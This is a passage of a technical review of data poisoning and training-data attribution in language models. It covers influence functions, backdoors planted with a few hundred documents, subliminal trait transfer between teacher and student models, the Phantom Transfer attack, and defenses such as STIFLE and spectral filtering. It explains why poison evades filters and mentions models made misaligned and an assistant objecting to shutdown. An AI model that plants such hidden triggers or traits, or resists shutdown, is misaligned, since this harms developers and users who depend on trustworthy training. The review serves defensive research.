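The measurement f can be internal to the model rather than an output. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) set f to the strength of an internal direction, such as one associated with an "evil" persona, and estimated which training examples strengthened it. Even a single direction can depend on many examples, since half of the examples in each of the paper's training sets were misaligned and any of them could have contributed.

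### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that training reached a unique minimum of the loss. Language model training usually stops well short of one, and the Hessian may have no inverse. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) replaces the Hessian with a related matrix that never has negative curvature and adds a constant, called damping, that makes it invertible. The formula then instead approximates how the finished model would change if it trained a little more on z while staying close to its current parameters and outputs. It can miss an example that changed the course of training early on.

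The Hessian's size is another obstacle, since it would have about 2.7 × 10^21 entries for a model with 52 billion parameters. Grosse and colleagues used an approximation called EK-FAC, which treats the layers as independent and builds each layer's curvature from two much smaller matrices. They also ignored the parameters of the attention layers. To check the approximation, they compared its scores with the local change described above, because retraining a language model without each example would have taken too much compute. Comparing only the two gradients, without the curvature, takes less compute but was less accurate in their tests.

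Even with these shortcuts, scoring a whole corpus takes a lot of compute because every training document needs its own gradient. Researchers therefore score a sample, which may not contain the most influential documents.

### Measures of concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of total influence held by the top k percent of examples. Researchers usually add up only the positive scores, since positive and negative ones would cancel.

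A second measure is how quickly the highest scores fall off. They often follow a power law, in which the fraction of scores above x is

(x/x_min)^(−(α−1))

Here x_min is the score at which the tail begins, and α is the exponent. A low exponent means a heavy tail, in which a few scores are far larger than the rest. For α above 2, the top fraction p of the tail holds a share of the tail's total equal to

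p^((α−2)/(α−1))

At α = 2.1, the top 1% of scores make up about 66% of the total, and at α = 4 they make up about 5%. Scaling every score by the same factor changes neither the exponent nor the top-k share.

A third measure is the number of training examples in the smallest set whose removal ends the behavior. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, looked for such sets in simple text classifiers. Trying every possible set would take far too long, so they ranked the training examples by estimated influence on a single prediction and added up the scores until the total suggested that removing those examples should flip the prediction. In a refined version, they then searched for a smaller set within the first.

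For a movie review classifier based on word counts, the refined method found a set for 78% of test reviews, averaging 151 examples. Retraining without those examples almost always flipped the prediction. For one review, the set was a single training example with similar vocabulary. For a student essay classifier, the method found a set only 12% of the time. The sets it finds may not be the smallest possible, and Yang and colleagues note that several different sets can flip the same prediction.

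### A heavy tail with small individual influences

Grosse and colleagues applied influence functions to four language models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. Their queries included factual statements, math problems and conversations, such as one in which an AI assistant objects to being shut down. For each query, they scored millions of 512-token training sequences by how much another copy of the sequence would raise the log-probability of the response.

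Influence was highly concentrated by the top-k measure. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of sequences held 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the query. In the largest model, the top 500 scores from more than 5 million sequences followed a power law for most queries. For three queries, the exponents α were 2.1, 2.28 and 2.57, and the paper gives the standard deviation of these distributions as infinite. This is correct if α is defined as above, but the paper's formula has α where the one above has α − 1, which would make the standard deviation finite.

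Individual influences, however, were small. A score of 1 means that one additional copy of the sequence would multiply the probability of the whole response by e (about 2.7). For the eight queries the team plotted for the largest model, no sequence scored above 1, and scores above 0.1 were rare. A score of 0.1 raises the probability by about 11%, which is little for a long response. For example, the assistant's objection to being shut down is about 60 words long. If the model assigned each word a probability of one in three, the response's log-probability would be about −66, and a sequence with a score of 0.1 would account for around 0.15% of that total. Grosse and colleagues concluded that the responses came from many training examples together.

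A distribution can be both heavy-tailed and diffuse because a small percentage of a corpus is still a large number of documents. In a scan of 5 million sequences, the top 1% is 50,000 sequences. Even if they account for 52% of the positive influence, each contributes an average of 0.001% of it. The most influential sequence may have hundreds of times that share and still contribute little to the response.

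The exponent also determines how quickly the top example's share of total influence shrinks as the corpus grows. In a power law with α between 2 and 3, the largest of n scores grows roughly as n^(1/(α−1)), while the total grows as n. With a thousand times more data, the largest example's share falls about twelvefold at α = 2.57, but less than twofold at α = 2.1. At the lower exponent, a few examples could therefore keep a noticeable share even in a huge corpus, so the absolute scores are stronger evidence that influence is diffuse than the exponent, which can't establish it alone.

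Errors in the scores could make influence look more or less concentrated than it is. Many sequences probably have small positive or negative scores that are mostly noise. Leaving out the negative scores inflates the total, so the top 1% may hold more of the real influence than the figures suggest. The scan also covered only part of the corpus, and the team expected to have missed some sequences with even higher scores.

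More importantly, these were ordinary behaviors, which millions of documents can support. A rare trigger appears in almost no clean documents, so the poisoned documents should have nearly all the influence on what the model associates with that trigger.

### Facts and reasoning

The type of behavior also affects how concentrated influence is. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) compared influence on answers to 40 factual questions and 40 simple math problems in two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. The researchers scored the influence of 5 million documents (about 2.5 billion tokens) on each answer, then divided each score by the information in the answer so that scores could be compared across answers of different lengths.

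Individual documents usually had less influence on math answers than on factual ones. The documents that influenced one math problem also tended to influence others of the same type, suggesting that the models had learned a general procedure. The documents that influenced factual answers mostly differed from question to question. Among the 500 most influential documents, the researchers found the answer to 55% of the factual questions for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, compared with 7.4% and 0% of the math problems.

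By these results, facts depend more on particular documents, and math is more diffuse. But the power law gave the opposite ranking in the larger model, where influence fell off slightly faster for math than for facts, so the top documents held a larger share of the total for math. The two results are compatible because a small total can still be unevenly divided. Ruis and colleagues suggest that a model may have to see a fact many times to memorize it, which would spread the influence over many documents. They also warn that the difference in the larger model could be noise, since the top document for the math problem with the steepest curve was unrelated to the problem.

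The sample is a more serious problem if the documents that matter are rare. Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that math could depend on a few documents they did not sample. They think this unlikely, partly because the influential documents they found were clearly relevant. A backdoor, however, probably would depend on documents missing from the sample. A sample of 2.5 billion tokens is about 1% of the largest corpus in Souly and colleagues' experiments and would contain only two or three of 250 poisoned documents. A study of such a sample could find only weak influences even if those 250 documents caused the whole behavior.

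### Testing the scores by retraining

None of these scores shows that removing the top documents would change the model. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence functions find the data a model actually learned from. They chose a grammatical pattern or a fact, removed the sentences that contained it from the training data, and trained a second model on the rest. They kept only the test sentences that the model trained on all the data got right and the second model got wrong, because that difference is evidence that the removed data mattered. Then they checked whether the training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed data.

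The models had the GPT-2 architecture, and the largest training set held 5.6 billion tokens. The share of the ten top-ranked sentences that came from the removed data varied widely. It was up to 86% for one pattern, sentences such as "There are few cars." For reflexive pronouns such as "himself," it was 30%, although a standard keyword search found the right sentences every time. For facts, it was at most 35%. Many of the other top-ranked sentences were still related to the test sentence, for example by mentioning Paris but not France.

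The researchers removed every sentence that mentioned both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, and in many cases those that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the data fell surprisingly little, from 18.8% to 15.1% for one corpus and from 20.5% to 17.3% for another. Some facts may therefore rest on indirect evidence spread across the corpus, which is consistent with diffuse influence. But the test was multiple choice, and deleting a name from the data also made the model less likely to choose it as a wrong answer to other questions, which may have kept accuracy up. The researchers trained each model only once, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

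Paulo and colleagues retrained many more times, to study a behavior they had planted. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. They then retrained the model without a fifth of the examples, choosing that fifth in different ways, and averaged each result over 12 runs.

| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
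|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| A random fifth | about 45% |
| The fifth with the most influence | about 40% |
| The fifth with the least influence | almost 55% |

The scores identified examples that mattered more than others, but the behavior didn't depend on any one fifth of the data. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) reached roughly the full rate, while training on 1% (about 59) did not. Repeating the most influential 1% to match the number of training steps used with the full dataset recovered most of the effect. The behavior therefore seems to have a threshold, as a backdoor does, and the full dataset has about twenty times as many examples as the behavior needs.

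### Five hundred documents when 250 are enough

The gibberish backdoor illustrates how a surplus of poisoned documents affects influence. Souly and colleagues could plant it with 250 poisoned documents but not with 100. Suppose a corpus contains 500 poisoned documents and the developer removes some of them before training.

If 500 poisoned documents install a backdoor, removing any one of them leaves 499, and the backdoor still works. Every leave-one-out effect is therefore close to zero, and so is their sum. Yet removing all 500 eliminates the backdoor, so the group accounts for the whole behavior. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) describes the same problem for any cluster of similar training examples.

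The smallest set whose removal ends the behavior is large and far from unique. Since 250 documents are enough to produce the behavior and 100 are not, the developer has to remove at least 251 of the 500, and removing 400 would end it. If the documents are interchangeable, any set of the right size works, and there are about 10^149 ways to choose 251 documents from 500.

The regression in the previous section shows the same effect without a sharp threshold. With plenty of clean data, n poisoned examples give a trigger weight of n/(n + λ), where the penalty λ is 50. For 500 examples, the weight is 500/550, or 0.909. The influence function is the slope of this curve, λ/(n + λ)², which is 0.000165 per example at n = 500. The table compares the actual drop in the trigger weight with the sum of the individual influences.

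| Poisoned examples removed | Trigger weight left | Actual drop | Sum of individual influences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.00017 | 0.00017 |
| 250 | 0.833 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 400 | 0.667 | 0.242 | 0.066 |
| 490 | 0.167 | 0.742 | 0.081 |
| 500 | 0 | 0.909 | 0.083 |

The formula is accurate for removing one example, but its estimate for removing all 500 is eleven times too low. In general, it underestimates the effect of removing the whole group by a factor of (n + λ)/λ, so the error grows with the number of redundant examples. Part of the reason is that the model has already learned from the examples. In a logistic regression classifier, an example's gradient is proportional to the difference between the predicted probability and the correct answer. Once the model gives the planted answer with 99.9% confidence, each poisoned example's gradient is a thousandth of its maximum size. This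 explanation fits gibberish less well, because no model can predict random text. The gradients stay large, but they point toward different random words and largely cancel.

Summed influences may rank groups correctly even when they misestimate the size of the effects. Koh and colleagues removed 1,700 groups of related examples from each of five datasets, with each group containing up to a quarter of the data, and retrained a logistic regression each time. The summed influences usually underestimated the actual effects, but the rank correlation between the two was 0.89 or higher. They also constructed cases in which the ranking fails, and their models were much simpler than a language model.

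More accurate estimates must account for how examples interact. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for every pair of examples in a group, which is large if both push the measured behavior the same way. On six combinations of datasets and small models, this matched retraining better than the plain sum did. It would not help in the regression above, because the term depends on the curvature of the measurement f, and f there is the trigger weight, which has none. In that regression, the plain sum ignores the change in H when examples are removed, which leaves fewer examples to resist further movement. Koh and colleagues analyze an alternative that recalculates H without the removed examples, and it gives the exact answer for a regression like this one. But it needs a new calculation for every group, and the group must be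 chosen beforehand.

Another approach is to average a document's effect over many random subsets of the training data, which reduces the redundancy. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (2022) analyzes influence defined this way. Suppose the backdoor needs at least 175 documents and each subset contains a random 35% of the 500. Most subsets contain close to 175, and a given document decides the outcome in about 4% of them. Its influence is no longer zero, but measuring it requires training a model on each of many subsets.

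At the threshold, adding up the influence of each document instead overstates their total effect. If exactly 175 documents are present and all are needed, removing any one ends the behavior, so each has full influence and the sum is 175 times the total effect. Real thresholds are less sharp because success depends partly on chance. If the probability of success rises from 0 at 100 documents to 1 at 250, each additional document raises it by an average of 0.67 percentage points. Detecting a difference that small when the success rate is near one half would take about 45,000 independent training runs with the document and as many without it.

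The influence of an example depends on what else is in the training data. Clarke and colleagues' German experiment needed both the poisoned and the clean lists, so removing either group eliminates the effect, and the two groups' influences add up to twice the actual effect. When poisoned examples are redundant, removing any one of them changes little, so their individual influences add up to much less than their combined effect.

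Because of the threshold, when there is more poison than the attack needs, each poisoned document has little influence on its own but the group has a large influence. The 500 documents in this example make up about 0.0003% of the tokens in the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus and are responsible for the entire backdoor, so their influence as a group is sparse. Testing the documents by removing one at a time would show no influence.

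## Poison that no single example reveals

Most of the poisoned documents described so far contain the behavior they teach, so a careful reader who came across one could notice something wrong. In other poisoned data, each example looks harmless, and the model changes because thousands of examples push it slightly in the same direction. The German number lists of Clarke and colleagues worked this way, through subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues described in *Language Models Transmit Behavioural Traits through Hidden Signals in Data*, published in Nature in April 2026.

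### A preference hidden in numbers

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the basic experiment, which works like the German one but has no trigger. The researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and train the student only on lists of numbers that the teacher generates. When asked for its favorite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before training. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for some animals in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Misaligned behavior can pass from teacher to student in the same way.

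The transfer depends on teacher and student starting from the same weights. In *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a Qwen student trained on lists from a misaligned Qwen teacher gave misaligned answers 45.2% of the time. With lists from a Llama or Gemma teacher, the rate was at most 0.4%.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. As Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) summarize it in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student's parameters toward the teacher's, whatever the output is about. An approximation from *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026) shows the reason. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + Δ, where Δ is the small change that gives the teacher its trait. If the student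 trains to match the teacher's next-token probabilities on some text, its first step is roughly

η F Δ

where η is the learning rate. F is the Fisher matrix, which measures how strongly each change in the parameters alters the model's predictions on that text. The part of this step that points along Δ is proportional to

Δᵀ F Δ

This is an average of squares, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only if the trait has no effect on the predictions. Training the student even on a list of numbers therefore moves it partly toward the trait. If the student starts from different weights, Δ also includes every other difference between the two models, and matching the teacher's numbers doesn't necessarily bring the student any closer to the trait.

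### How little one example contributes

The student in these experiments trains only on the numbers sampled from the teacher, not on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a teacher with a preference for cats outputs a certain number 1.1% of the time and a neutral teacher outputs it 1.0% of the time. A single appearance of that number is almost no evidence of a preference for cats.

Such weak evidence adds up over many lists. Suppose each list pushes the student toward the trait by an average amount μ, but the push varies randomly from list to list by about 50μ, so the effect of any one list is almost entirely noise. After n lists, the average pushes add up to nμ, while the random variation grows only to about 50μ√n. The two are equal at 2,500 lists, and at 10,000 the total push is twice the random variation.

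In a similar measurement, Liu and colleagues scored each list by how much more likely the model is to produce it under the biased instruction than under neutral ones. The average score of a biased teacher's lists can't be negative, but individual lists can score below zero. Among 1,000 lists, the correlation between a list's score and the effect of training on it for one step was only 0.05 to 0.27, depending on the model and trait. They then sorted the lists into ten groups by score and trained a student on each group for 200 steps. The correlation between a group's average score and how far its student moved toward the trait was 0.77 to 0.85. Averaging alone would raise the correlation, and each of these correlations is based on ten students. Still, this is what we would expect from diffuse influence, where scores are nearly useless for one example but informative for a large group.

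Chen and colleagues asked why the transfer usually takes tens of thousands of examples. A few hundred lists might contain too little information about the trait, or too much noise might obscure it. They gave the teacher its trait by adding a known vector to its activations, then trained a vector in the student and compared the two. A few hundred lists were enough for an almost perfect match when the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities, but tens of thousands still fell well short when it trained only on the sampled numbers.

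So the information was there, and the extra lists served to average out the noise. Under their approximation, the noise in the student's estimate, after long training, has a variance of

1/(Nλ)

in each direction, where N is the number of training tokens and λ is how strongly that direction affects the predictions. Training for longer on the same lists makes the problem worse, because the student begins to fit the noise. With 500 lists the match was best after 100 steps, and with 8,000 lists after 880. Fresh answers to the same 500 prompts helped as much as entirely new prompts did. The experiment covers only traits that a single vector can represent.

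*Subliminal Corruption* (Vir and Bhatnagar, 2025) reports a much lower threshold. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became highly sycophantic after training on about 250 number lists from a sycophantic teacher. Souly and colleagues also reported a figure of 250 documents, but the match is probably a coincidence, since 250 was one of only seven amounts tested in *Subliminal Corruption*. The evidence is weak because a small text-similarity model did the scoring.

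### Few tokens and few directions

Influence that is spread across many examples can still be concentrated in a few tokens. In *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues traced the signal to "divergence tokens," the rare positions in a list where teachers with different preferences would pick different numbers. Nief and colleagues report that the transfer disappears when training skips these positions. A developer can't easily filter them out, though, because finding them requires comparing teachers with different traits, so the developer must already suspect a particular trait.

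In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that the signal is also concentrated inside the model. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. The team computed one for the teacher by averaging the difference between its activations with the biased instruction and with a neutral one. During fine-tuning, the student's activations shifted in nearly the same direction. Removing the vector from the teacher while it wrote the lists prevented almost all of the transfer. Undoing the corresponding shift in the fine-tuned student removed more than half of the preference.

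The vector also helps predict which traits will transfer. Across 16 animals, students learned to prefer most of those whose vectors changed the untrained model's favorite animal (rank correlation 0.75). The vector had no effect for four animals, and none of these preferences transferred.

Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that one direction is the whole explanation. Their students acquired a steering vector only if the teacher's preference had come from one. When the preference came from a biased instruction, students learned it at least as well, but their activations showed no matching direction. This may contradict Blank and colleagues less than it seems, because the two studies used different methods. Hadley and Gultepe derived their reference vector from questions about each animal and measured the student's shift across its whole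 answer, while Blank and colleagues derived theirs from the instruction and measured the shift at the marker that opens the answer.

Where the measurement is taken could matter because the effect depends heavily on context. Nief and colleagues trained Qwen students with Qwen's default system prompt, which introduces the model by name. In one setting, the student named the wolf as its favorite animal in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. The original model's rate was 8.9%. For cats and eagles, switching on the fine-tuned weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect. The default prompt had in practice become an unintended trigger.

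Subliminal learning is also fragile in other ways. It was strongest in adapters of intermediate size, and both Nief and colleagues and Blank and colleagues found that it disappeared when they fine-tuned all of a model's weights. Hadley and Gultepe report that, in earlier work, shuffling the numbers or paraphrasing the text also destroyed the signal. An attacker who relied on subliminal learning would need to know the victim's starting model and hope that the victim's training method preserved the effect.

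### Phantom Transfer

Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, developed an attack with fewer of these restrictions. The poisoned data consists of short, ordinary-looking answers to everyday requests, and training on it gives a model a favorable attitude toward a chosen subject. The main experiments used Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom as subjects. The researchers measured success by how often the model named the subject in answer to 50 questions about its favorites.

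The attack worked on nearly every combination of subject and model, including models from a different family than the one that wrote the data. It succeeded on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, while versions trained on clean data scored near zero. Results varied widely on three models the team added later. Qwen3-14B named Reagan in 96% of answers and Catholicism in 12%, while Gemma 4 named Reagan in 6% and Catholicism in 38%.

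The team tried 11 defenses that inspect or change the data before training, including a control that removes a random tenth of the examples. Several others relied on information that no real defender would have. For example, one used a language model given a full description of the attack and its target, and one used a classifier trained on actual poisoned examples. Another defense used a model to paraphrase every answer. The table shows the attack success rate on GPT-4.1 Mini after four of these defenses.

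| Subject | Random tenth removed | Informed language model as filter | Every answer paraphrased | Classifier trained on the poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 66% | 46% | 32% | 34% |
| Reagan | 78% | 68% | 24% | 56% |
| Stalin | 59% | 55% | 22% | 0% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 32% | 52% | 36% |

Paraphrasing cut the Reagan rate by more than two thirds, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they describe the reductions from paraphrasing and from the informed filter as marginal. The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely. But no defense worked on all four subjects, and most of the remaining rates are far above those of clean models. With 50 questions per test, differences of ten points could be due to chance. Statistical outlier filters, which look for examples that stand out from the rest, also failed.

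The main datasets in these tests were harder to filter than those in a realistic attack would be, because every example was poisoned. Removing some examples left the poison share at 100%, so a filter could succeed only by removing the most potent examples or by removing so many that little training data remained. Still, the filters based on word frequencies and language models would probably have done little for a mixed dataset either, because they caught at most 6% of the poisoned examples and flagged clean ones at a similar rate.

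### Why share matters here

Draganov and colleagues tested how much poison the attack needs by mixing poisoned and clean examples in datasets of 5,000 and 10,000. The attack worked as well with 2,000 poisoned examples in the smaller dataset as with 4,000 in the larger one, so doubling the count made no difference while the share stayed at 40%. Souly and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors, where success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share. Draganov and colleagues' evidence is thinner, because they varied the dataset size only twofold, compared with a hundredfold in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments.

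This is probably because Phantom Transfer's basic version has no trigger. It shifts the model's attitude in general, so every clean example pulls it back toward the model's normal attitude, as in the regression without a trigger feature.

If this explanation is right, a version of the attack with a trigger should depend on the poison count instead. Draganov and colleagues built one in which mentions of Reagan make the model more favorable to Catholicism. The effect appeared in all four main models and survived paraphrasing and the informed filter. But mentions of the United States also set it off to a lesser degree, and swapping the trigger and the subject worked much worse. They used 25,000 poisoned and 25,000 clean examples and did not vary the mixture, so the prediction remains untested. The closest evidence comes from the German number lists, which had a trigger and were more effective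 with clean data.

It is still unclear what in the data the models learn from. Shared starting weights can't be the explanation, because the attack works across model families. A single steering vector doesn't seem to explain it either. When the researchers used one to generate the training data, the answers openly praised the subject, yet the trained models usually named it or something closely related less than 20% of the time. The researchers call this result confusing. They suggest that different models learn similar associations between a subject and certain ways of wording or framing things, and that the poisoned answers contain faint traces of those associations.

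The effect of different prompts fits that idea. On Gemma 3, 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, which leave room for choices of wording, produced a success rate above 50%. The same number of answers to more constrained requests produced a rate below 20%. When mixed with the open-ended examples, poisoned answers to the most constrained questions helped the attack more than clean answers did. These poisoned answers may contain a little of the poison, or they may only counteract it less than clean data does.

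We can therefore call subliminal learning "diffuse" with more certainty than Phantom Transfer. For the number lists, there is direct evidence that single examples contribute little and that the signal is concentrated in particular tokens and, at least in some students, in one direction. For Phantom Transfer, the evidence is only that the filters failed, and they may have missed influential examples. The classifier's success against the Stalin attack doesn't settle this, because the attack may have failed for lack of examples. The classifier sorted examples into one clean and four poisoned classes with only about 30% accuracy, and it discarded everything it didn't label clean. Even random guessing would have removed four fifths of the data.

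### Learned text that is absent from the corpus

A model can also learn a specific piece of text that appears nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026), in *Winter Soldier*, planted secret sequences in language models during pretraining, each a random prompt paired with a random response. Poisoned text made up less than 0.005% of the training tokens and contained none of these sequences. The method is intended as a defense that would let the owner of a dataset test whether someone has trained a model on it.

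The method uses documents whose gradients point in nearly the same direction as the secret sequence's gradient, so training on them has a similar effect to training on the secret. Bouaziz and colleagues tested this on models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The largest trained on 10 billion tokens, of which fewer than 500,000 were poison. That is close to the 420,000 tokens in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, although the implanted behaviors are very different.

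Success here meant that the tokens of the secret response ranked among the model's most likely predictions. A random token from a vocabulary of 49,136 has a 0.04% chance of ranking in the top 20. A few such hits are therefore enough for the owner to be nearly certain that the model trained on the data, and for the largest model the probability of getting so many by chance was about 10^−55. This figure measures the strength of that evidence, not how often the model would write out the secret response, so it isn't comparable to an attack success rate.

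Winter Soldier differs from subliminal learning in where the evidence is hidden. Its influence is sparse, since each secret depends on a few dozen distinct documents that recur in the corpus. These documents are mostly jumbled words, and an off-the-shelf quality classifier marked every one as low quality. But a developer who discovered the secret response and searched the corpus for it would not find it.

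### Defenses that look at the model's changes

If neither readers nor filters can find the poison in the data, a developer can look for its effect on the model during or after training. While the student trains, Liu and colleagues track how far it has moved in the direction of a known trait and add a penalty once it leaves a narrow range. On Qwen, this lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 29.55% to 6.45% and the preference for owls from 30.7% to 1.7%, with almost no loss of accuracy on the number task. On Llama, where most traits hardly transferred even without the penalty, it lowered accuracy by about four points. The method works only for traits that the developer has thought to measure.

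Egan and colleagues removed that requirement in October 2026. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets for different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each dataset and compares the resulting weight changes. The changes that come from learning task skills vary between datasets, while those that come from a hidden trait of the teacher should appear in all of them to about the same degree.

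The method therefore looks for the direction with the most consistent change. It computes

S⁻¹ Δ̄

where Δ̄ is the average weight change and S is the matrix of variances and covariances across datasets. In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance. Suppose the updates move the model by 5 units on average along some skill, with a variance of 4, and by 1 unit along the trait, with a variance of 0.01. The plain average points mostly toward the skill. After the division, the skill counts for 1.25 and the trait for 100.

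To test this, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B teachers animal preferences and had them write data for ten tasks, including number lists, code, math solutions and news summaries. For each task they evaluated, they estimated the trait's direction from the other nine and removed it from the student. In every case they examined, removing the direction at some strength eliminated the preference without harming performance on the task. The direction also helped them identify the trait. When they subtracted five to eight times as much of it as the update contained, the model began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France.

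The method always returns some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so a person still has to interpret it. The tests covered only one model, small adapters and animal preferences. The method also assumes a single teacher that expresses its trait equally in everything it writes. This assumption fits a developer who trains new models on an older one's output better than it fits an outside attacker, who may poison only one dataset among many from different sources. Egan and colleagues did not test traits that appear only with a trigger, and a backdoor of that kind may not be equally present in every dataset.

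## Filtering poisoned examples out of the training data

Removing all the poisoned examples before training would stop the attack, whatever behavior it was meant to plant. To find them, a filter must rely on some difference between poisoned and clean examples. The best-known filters look for poisoned examples that form a distinct group, which gets harder as their share of the training data falls.

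### Outliers within a class

Researchers built the first backdoor filters for image classifiers, which sort pictures into a few labeled classes. An attacker typically adds a small mark to pictures of cars, labels them "cat" and slips them into the training set. *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) found that the trained network's activations can expose these pictures. Because the mark reliably predicts the label, the network learns to represent it strongly. This makes the marked cars separable from real cats in the activations, even though they are not separable in the raw pixels.

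The method starts by training a network on the untrusted data. For each label, it collects one activation vector per training example, finds the direction in which these vectors vary most, and scores each example by its squared distance from the label's average along that direction. The developer then deletes the highest-scoring examples, removing 1.5 times as many as the attacker could have planted, and trains a new network on the rest.

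Tran and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each of ten classes. When they added 500 poisoned images to a class, the filter left at most seven in any run with their main network. When they added 250, it left 57 in one run, but these were too few to keep the backdoor working. The retrained network misclassified 2.0% of marked images, compared with 1.2% for a network trained on clean data.

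*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from the same observation. For each label, the method reduces the activations of the network's last hidden layer to a few dimensions and splits the examples into two clusters. It splits clean classes too, so the developer then has to decide whether one of the clusters is poison. Clean classes tended to split into halves of similar size, whereas a poisoned class split into a large cluster and a small one. The developer can also retrain without the suspicious cluster and let the new network classify it. If the new network classifies most of a cluster labelled "cat" as cars, the cluster is probably poison. In a small test on movie reviews, positive reviews that carried a trigger and a "negative" label also formed their own cluster.

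### How far away the poison has to be

Tran and colleagues proved a condition under which their method works. Let ε be the poison share within a class, Δ the difference between the average activations of poisoned and clean examples, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. Along the line that joins the two averages, the variance of the mixed data is

(1 − ε) × clean variance + ε × poison variance + ε(1 − ε)‖Δ‖²

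The last term comes from the distance between the groups. The method finds the direction of greatest variance, which is sure to point toward the poison only if this term is large compared with σ². For a small ε, that means ‖Δ‖² must be large compared with σ²/ε.

The clean outliers lead to the same requirement. By Chebyshev's inequality, at most a fraction σ²/t² of the clean examples lie farther than t from their average in a given direction. To keep this fraction below ε, so that clean outliers do not outnumber the poison, t has to exceed σ/√ε. Tran and colleagues combine the two requirements into the condition

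‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

They call their choice of constants somewhat arbitrary, and the finite-sample version uses 10 instead of 6. The dependence on 1/ε matters more. The poison has to lie about 11 standard deviations from the clean average when it makes up 5% of the data, and about 2,450 when it makes up one part in a million.

In the largest pretraining experiment by Souly and colleagues, about one document in a million was poisoned. That is 250 of about 260 million documents, if the 260 billion training tokens came from web documents averaging 1,000 tokens each. When the number of poisoned documents stays constant, the required distance grows with the square root of the corpus size. It would be about 540 standard deviations for their 12-billion-token corpus and almost 12,000 for Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens. Many language models rescale each layer's activations to a fixed length, which limits how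 far apart two activations can be. In a layer with 5,000 dimensions where clean activations vary equally in all directions around zero, that limit is about 140 standard deviations.

Meeting the condition guarantees detection, but detection can also succeed without it. Statistics that Tran and colleagues published for two backdoors suggest that the poisoned images were only four to six standard deviations away, while the formula requires about eight. But when the formula requires thousands of standard deviations, a method that works at half the required distance helps little.

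Clustering has the same limit. An algorithm that splits data into two clusters looks for the split that removes the most variance. Separating the poison removes about ε‖Δ‖², while cutting a bell-shaped cloud of clean examples through the middle removes 0.64σ². If one example in a million is poisoned, separating the poison removes more variance only if it lies more than about 800 standard deviations away.

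Pretraining text also has no labels, whereas both methods compare examples within a labeled class, where clean examples resemble one another. Tran and colleagues' filter still worked when they merged cats and dogs into one class, but a web corpus mixes far more than two kinds of document. A developer could sort the corpus into small groups and test each one, but this would help only if the sorting happened to put the poisoned documents together, so that they made up a larger share of their group than of the whole corpus.

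A high share of poisoned examples doesn't guarantee that filtering will work either. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) tested spectral signatures on an attack whose poisoned images have activations close to those of clean ones. Although 100 of the 800 images were poisoned and the filter was given the class to search, none of the 135 images it flagged was poisoned for most pairs of classes. Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues, also survived both spectral signatures and activation clustering.

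### Telling a trigger from an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that no filter can work without assumptions, because a trigger is a feature of the data like any other. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image dataset, and left the labels correct. A network trained on these images leans toward "cat" when a hat is added to another picture. A dataset in which many cats wore hats would have the same effect, so nothing in the data distinguishes the attack from a pattern that arose by accident when the images were collected. They also found a backdoor that nobody had planted, in which adding a tennis ball to a picture of a fish makes a normally trained network answer "tennis ball."

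Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by what they assume.

| Assumption | Defenses that rely on it | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples form a separate group in the activations | Spectral signatures, activation clustering | The attacker keeps the activations close to those of clean examples |
| The trigger has a known form, such as a small patch | Searches for such triggers | The trigger is large but looks natural, like the hat |
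| Training on poison does not improve accuracy on clean data | Tests of how groups of examples affect one another | The poisoned examples have correct labels |
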